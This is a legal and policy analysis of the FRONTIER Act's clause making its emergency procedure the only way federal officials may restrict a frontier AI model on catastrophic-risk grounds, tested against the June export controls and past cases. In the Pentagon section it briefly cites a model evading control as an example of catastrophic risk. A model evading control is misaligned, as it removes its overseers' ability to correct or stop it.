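The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of suspending, restricting, conditioning or otherwise limiting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. "Effect" covers indirect action against a developer, such as ordering a cloud company to stop renting computers to it. "Purpose" covers an attempt that has not yet worked. "Conditioning" would cover a rule requiring a government test before a company releases a model.

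The clause does not protect models below the computing threshold, because they are not frontier models. It also omits storage, so an official could use another law to make a company move a model's weights to a safer server.

#### For what reason

The clause applies only to actions that rest "in whole or in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who worries about both Chinese competition and biological weapons cannot avoid it by listing competition as the first reason.

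The clause does not specify whether a judge should consider the reason officials gave or their real reason. If only the stated reason counted, officials could avoid the clause by leaving out the word "catastrophic". A judge would therefore have good reason to look further, as the Supreme Court did when it rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for the census citizenship question. But the developer would need to prove that officials thought its model might kill people, which would be awkward while it was telling customers that the model was safe.

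The meaning of "imminent" is disputed. A broad reading gives the Secretary of Commerce more power to issue emergency orders, but it also closes more of the other legal routes. A developer would therefore want the narrow reading when contesting an emergency order and the broad one when contesting an export-control letter, and the government would want the opposite in each case.

#### Other laws and the right to sue

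Another law can authorise an action covered by the clause only if that law "expressly refers to this section". Broad phrases in older statutes, such as "national security", would no longer be enough.

An action that breaks this rule is "unenforceable", and the developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to declare it unlawful or block it. This right to sue is valuable against export controls, because the main export statute exempts them from ordinary administrative review. The developer also would not have to wait for a final order before suing, whereas under the emergency procedure it would.

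Few companies would ignore an order they considered unenforceable, because a willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a judge might later decide that officials had acted for some other reason. A careful developer would obey and ask for a preliminary injunction.

Only a developer "against which such an action is directed" can use this right. Legion, the legal technology company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June, could not have used it. If officials sent their order to a cloud company instead, the developer might have no claim under the clause, even though the clause covers the order's effect on the developer. Congress could fix this by letting any developer sue if the action limits its work.

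The right to sue also conflicts with the bar on early court challenges to provisional orders. Read literally, an action "not taken in accordance with this section" includes a provisional order that breaks section 8's rules, so a developer could claim the right to sue at once. The government would probably win that dispute, because the bar specifically mentions provisional orders and its only exception is for constitutional claims.

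### The other two drafts

Under Anthropic's draft, only a judge acting at Commerce's request could suspend work on a model or its use. The News International reports that the draft explicitly bars anyone else in the federal government from doing so, and its account does not limit the bar to catastrophic risk. If that account is accurate, officials could not avoid the bar by giving a different reason, so it would be harder to evade than the FRONTIER Act's clause.

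Anthropic's broad wording might block orders that have nothing to do with a catastrophe. Suppose the Commerce Department wanted to stop a foreign military from using an American model for ordinary planning. Its order would suspend part of the model's deployment, so the clause might bar it unless the draft makes an exception for exports.

The draft may be narrower than the FRONTIER Act in another respect. Its reported wording covers suspending a model, whereas the Act also covers restrictions and conditions. A rule requiring Anthropic to check each customer's identity might not count as a suspension. The News International's report also mentions neither the President nor a right to sue. After *Franklin*, the draft should name the President if Anthropic wants it to bind him.

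The AI Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a power without taking existing powers away from anyone. That fits the sponsors' aim of ensuring that somebody can act, but it does not stop officials from sending another export-control letter.

If Congress passed both House bills, the two powers could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would block a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. A Homeland Security order based on an incident that had already happened might survive, since the official could say the order responded to that incident and not to a future catastrophe. A combined bill should specify which Secretary goes first.

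### Two rules that are easy to confuse with exclusivity

Preemption and exclusive court jurisdiction also make one route displace others, and the FRONTIER Act contains both.

| Rule | Whom it limits | What it settles in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity among federal powers | Federal officials | Which federal law they must use against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Preemption of state law | States and local governments | Which rules they may impose on AI developers |
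| Exclusive jurisdiction | Courts and the people who sue | Where a challenge to an emergency order must go |

The Act could include any of these rules without the others. For example, Congress could let California keep its whole frontier AI law and still stop the Pentagon from suspending a model.

As introduced, the Act stops states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state power to suspend a dangerous model does not clearly fall under any of these. California could argue that it was still free to create one, but a developer would respond that it conflicted with the federal procedure. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under the revised summary of November 19, federal law would override only weaker state laws. A state suspension power would then have a better chance of surviving.

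The President cannot use exclusivity to remove state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that an executive order cannot remove them either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports his objections to a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, but it cannot create a new federal rule to override that law.

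### The argument for closing other routes

The case for exclusivity goes like this:

1. The limits on a suspension power protect a developer only if officials cannot get the same result without following them.
2. Officials under pressure tend to choose the law that constrains them least.
3. Some existing laws let them stop a model with fewer constraints.
4. Congress should therefore close those routes when it creates the new power.

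The June export controls are good evidence that less constrained laws exist. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) wrote that the government had improvised with powers never designed for frontier AI and had given Anthropic no due process. He thought this was a serious problem even if the controls were justified. But the episode does not show that officials would avoid a better law, because Congress had not given them one. Tariffs are a better test of whether they would.

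#### How the President replaced his tariffs

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that does not mention tariffs or limit their rates. Other statutes explicitly allow tariffs but with restrictions, and some require an investigation first. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows quick action but caps the tariff at 15% and ends it after 150 days unless Congress extends it.

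On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs. The President announced a new 10% global tariff under section 122 the same day.

The President started with the law that limited him least and moved to a more restrictive one when a court closed the first route. This strongly supports the claim about officials' behaviour, though one President's trade policy cannot show how every official would act. It also shows that closing a route can still limit officials even if they quickly find another. Importers still paid a tariff, but the new one had a maximum rate and an end date.

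Section 122, the replacement law, deals with problems in the balance of payments (all the money flowing in and out of a country). The Justice Department had earlier told a court that the section had no obvious application to trade deficits. Lawyers can often find a second statute whose wording is close enough, so an exclusivity clause has to cover laws that nobody has yet thought of using. The FRONTIER Act's rule about express references is a sensible way to do this.

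#### Safeguards on every route

Legal writers have said little about the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause. Rep. Trahan's office covers it in one sentence, saying the emergency power is the only way "any federal actor" may restrict a model on these grounds. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill and describes the emergency power but does not discuss exclusivity.

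*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, responds to the same worry about officials with a rival proposal. It calls for disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override for any attempt to restrict a model, "regardless of the authority used". The think tank, a frequent critic of President Trump, accepts that his administration may have had legitimate reasons for acting against Anthropic's models.

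Under that proposal, officials could still use export controls, but they would gain much less from them because the same safeguards would apply. Nobody would need to prove officials' real concern. Deciding what counts as restricting a model would be difficult. If every routine export licence required public disclosure and a chance for Congress to object, a great deal of ordinary work would slow down. Congress would also have to pass a new law to override a decision, since the Supreme Court has ruled out simpler legislative vetoes.

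Congress could combine the two approaches by keeping the FRONTIER Act's clause for catastrophic risks and requiring reasons, an end date and court review for any other federal order that takes a frontier model away from the general public.

### Testing the clause

#### The June export controls

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 clearly limited deployment, so the outcome would have depended on the government's reason for imposing them. Officials were worried that a bypass let people find and exploit software flaws. They did not publicly claim that it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, and the letter to Anthropic contained no specific explanation.

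Anthropic would have needed evidence that officials privately feared a catastrophe. An email predicting the collapse of the banking system would have given it a good case. If the emails had described a worrying but limited cyber risk, the clause would not have applied and the controls would have stood.

Winning might not have kept the models online. The Secretary of Commerce is responsible for both export controls and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, so he could have replaced the letter with a provisional order the same evening. Anthropic would then have had a stated basis, a hearing and a 45-day limit. The new order could also have covered Americans, who were not subject to the export controls.

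Anthropic's own clause would have been more likely to stop the June controls, provided that cutting off foreign nationals counts as suspending deployment.

#### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The FRONTIER Act's clause would almost certainly not have stopped the Pentagon, because neither the Pentagon's stated concern nor the motive a judge found was an imminent catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The stated concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. That danger comes from the company's conduct, while the Act's definition covers what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. Judge Lin found that the real motive was retaliation.

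A developer in that position would still have to rely on the First Amendment, due process and the limits in procurement law. The clause protects companies from officials who use the wrong law to address a catastrophe, but not from hostile officials in general.

#### A refusal to buy

The government can normally choose not to buy a product. If an agency turns down a model because it is expensive or performs badly, the clause has no effect.

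Suppose a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital stops using a model because its staff fear the model could cause a mass-casualty accident. Under a literal reading of the clause, the hospital has limited the model's deployment on a forbidden ground and would have to keep using it until the Secretary of Commerce issued an order. Congress cannot want that, and a judge would probably hold that a customer does not limit a developer's deployment just by declining to use its product.

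An exclusivity clause would be safer if it exempted an agency's decisions about its own use of AI models. The exemption should not cover an order like Hegseth's, which extended to contractors' private business with Anthropic.

Contract terms are harder to classify. HSF Kramer reports that the government proposed terms giving it unrestricted use of any AI tool it buys. A company that wants the contract may have to change its model, so the terms arguably "condition" deployment. But their purpose is to secure that use, not to prevent a catastrophe, so the clause would not cover them.

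#### A request instead of an order

After OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites. The think tank argues that such requests, backed by the threat of export controls, amount to a licensing system.

A request from officials can have the effect of limiting deployment, so the clause might cover a request made because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Calling that request unenforceable would change little, because requests aren't enforceable anyway. OpenAI could ask a judge to declare the request unlawful, but a company that has just agreed to cooperate with the government is unlikely to sue it.

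Some voluntary requests are useful. If an official phones a developer about a newly discovered bypass and the developer fixes it that afternoon, nobody needs a formal order. Congress could allow such requests but require officials to record them, report them to Congress and refrain from threatening other measures.

#### A smaller or more distant danger

Oddly, the clause restricts officials to section 8 only when the danger is large and imminent enough to meet the trigger. If they believe that a model is about to help cause $2 billion in damage, they must use section 8 and follow its procedure. If they expect only $300 million, they can use any other law that fits. They can also use other laws against a very large danger that is not yet imminent.

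| Question | A $2 billion danger, under section 8 | A $300 million danger, under export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Must officials give the developer reasons? | Yes, at least a preliminary basis | The June letter gave no specific explanation |
| Is there a guaranteed hearing? | Yes, if the developer asks in time | No |
| Does the order expire? | After 45 days at first | Not unless officials set a date |
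| Is ordinary court review available? | Yes, of a final order | Largely not |
| Whom can the order cut off? | Anyone | Foreign nationals |

An official who wanted to avoid the procedure would therefore have a reason to understate the danger, for example by calling it "a serious cyber concern" rather than "a possible catastrophe".

The advantage is limited, because neither export controls nor procurement law formally covers all of a model's users. Congress might also reasonably think that a power to stop a model completely needs more safeguards than a narrower law does. But the June shutdown showed that a limited law can have nearly the same effect as a full suspension.

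Restrictions on political content also fall outside the trigger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observes that American bills define catastrophic risk by large numbers of deaths or high damages, while EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and rights violations. An American official who restricted a model over its answers about an election would not be acting on catastrophic grounds, so the clause would not apply. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine secret demands about content. Developers would again have to rely on the First Amendment.

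Congress could remove the odd result by basing the clause on what officials do, regardless of why. For instance, the clause could bar federal officials from taking a frontier model away from the general public because of a danger of any size, except under the Act. It would exempt ordinary exports, purchases and criminal investigations.

That change would leave the government with no power to act against a moderate danger unless the Act also gave it milder powers. Fathom has asked for ways to make companies close safety gaps early. The Act could allow short orders that require a company to fix a specific fault, with a lower threshold for issuing them and no power to shut down the whole model. Such orders would meet Fathom's request and make a wider exclusivity clause much easier to justify.

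### What the government would lose

Agencies other than Commerce may be better placed to stop an attack. In 2021 the FBI got a judge's permission to remove malicious software from hundreds of computers running Microsoft Exchange, without first asking their owners. If a frontier model were attacking hospitals from a developer's own machines, FBI agents might want to disconnect those machines at once. The clause could stop them, because disconnecting the machines would limit the model's internal use on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk.

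The agents could call the Secretary of Commerce, whose order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Getting the order might take an hour if the two departments had practised, and much longer if they had not. The agents could also argue that they were stopping a crime, but a court would probably find that the danger was a substantial part of their reason for acting. A better law would let any federal law enforcement agency interrupt an attack in progress for 24 hours while Commerce decided whether to issue an order.

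The clause also removes the government's fallback if section 8 fails. If the Secretary misses the deadline for deciding a hearing request, the provisional order lapses on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. The clause would make an export-control letter about the same danger unlawful, so the model could go back online even if the government still thought it dangerous.

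The exclusivity clause is partly meant to stop officials from switching to another law, such as export controls, on day 46. If they could, the deadline would mean little. Letting a judge extend a missed deadline would deal with real emergencies without letting officials use whichever law they prefer.

Officials would lose less flexibility than the word "exclusive" suggests, because section 8 allows anything from blocking one group of users to a complete shutdown. The President would also keep a good deal of practical control, since he could urge the Secretary to issue an order and replace a Secretary who refused. But he could not restrict the model without a finding of danger, a time limit and eventual court review.

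### Can Congress bind the President?

A President might claim that the Constitution lets him protect the country regardless of what the statute requires. The leading case on that claim also involved a Secretary of Commerce.

#### *Youngstown* and its three categories

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal to grant such a power five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against the President by six votes to three.

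Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done:

- When Congress has authorised the action, the President's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the result is uncertain and often depends on the circumstances.
- When the action goes against the will of Congress, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

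The exclusivity clause would change how a court classified a repeat of the June controls. Today the government can say that Congress authorised them in the export statute. If officials imposed them again on grounds of catastrophic risk after the FRONTIER Act became law, they would be acting against the will of Congress, and the government would need a constitutional power strong enough to override the Act.

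Presidents rarely win that argument. One did in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Court let the President disregard a law about how passports describe Jerusalem, because he alone can recognise foreign governments. Stopping an American company from selling a product at home is much closer to seizing a steel mill. It also regulates commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control.

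The president's best case would be an attack already under way, such as a foreign army using a model to disable American defences. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Court accepted that President Lincoln could resist an armed attack without waiting for Congress. A court might well allow a brief emergency action on that basis, but an export control that stayed in place for months would be harder to justify.

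#### What happened to the surveillance law

Congress enacted an exclusivity clause in 1978, after investigations revealed that presidents had spied on Americans without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required an order from a special court for most electronic surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The Act made itself and the ordinary wiretap law the "exclusive means" for such surveillance, and it made surveillance a crime except "as authorized by statute".

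In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept calls and emails into or out of the United States without those court orders when officials suspected that someone involved had links to al-Qaeda. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005.

The Justice Department published its legal defence in January 2006. It mainly argued that Congress had authorised the surveillance three days after the September 11 attacks, when it passed a resolution allowing military force against those responsible. The department reasoned that intercepting an enemy's communications is a normal part of war, so the resolution counted as a statute authorising surveillance. It added that if the surveillance law still prohibited the surveillance, that law would unconstitutionally limit the President's power as commander in chief.

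The 1978 law allowed surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declared war. The resolution did not mention surveillance, and it is hard to believe that Congress used it to remove that limit without discussing the change. In June 2006, the Supreme Court rejected a similar use of the resolution in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a case about military trials.

A trial judge in Detroit held in August 2006 that the programme was unlawful, but no higher court ruled on the question. An appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their communications. By then, the administration had moved the programme under the special court's supervision.

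Congress strengthened the clause in 2008. Another law can now permit such surveillance only through "express statutory authorization", which rules out the argument that a general resolution permitted it implicitly. The FRONTIER Act's clause takes the same approach but is slightly stricter, because the other law must mention section 8 itself.

The original exclusivity clause did not prevent more than five years of surveillance outside its procedure, which is a discouraging sign of how far such a clause can restrain a determined President. Secrecy was a large part of the reason. A developer ordered to suspend a model would know about the order and have a clear right to sue, so a judge could rule within weeks. But the developer would have to be willing to go to court, and Anthropic was unwilling to do so in June.

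### Can Congress bind a later Congress?

One Congress cannot bind a later one, so a law passed in 2027 could repeal the exclusivity clause, make an exception to it or give the Pentagon its own suspension power. Without a constitutional amendment, no wording can prevent this.

The requirement that other laws refer expressly to section 8 therefore works differently for statutes passed before and after the FRONTIER Act. Congress can use it to narrow the 2018 export-control law because it is changing an existing law. For later statutes, the requirement is closer to an instruction to judges on how to read unclear wording.

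Congress put a similar instruction in the Administrative Procedure Act, which provides that later laws can depart from it only expressly. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a later immigration law with no explicit exemption had still replaced the Act's hearing rules for deportation cases. The Court did not want to make Congress use "magical passwords". It took the same view in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), when it applied shorter drug sentences to some earlier crimes even though an 1871 law seemed to require Congress to say so expressly.

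Suppose a future defence bill lets the Pentagon "suspend any frontier AI model that endangers military operations". A court would probably apply those words even if the bill did not mention section 8, because Congress had plainly addressed the suspension of frontier models. If the bill instead let the Pentagon take "all measures necessary to protect military systems", the developer would have the better argument that the exclusivity clause still applied.
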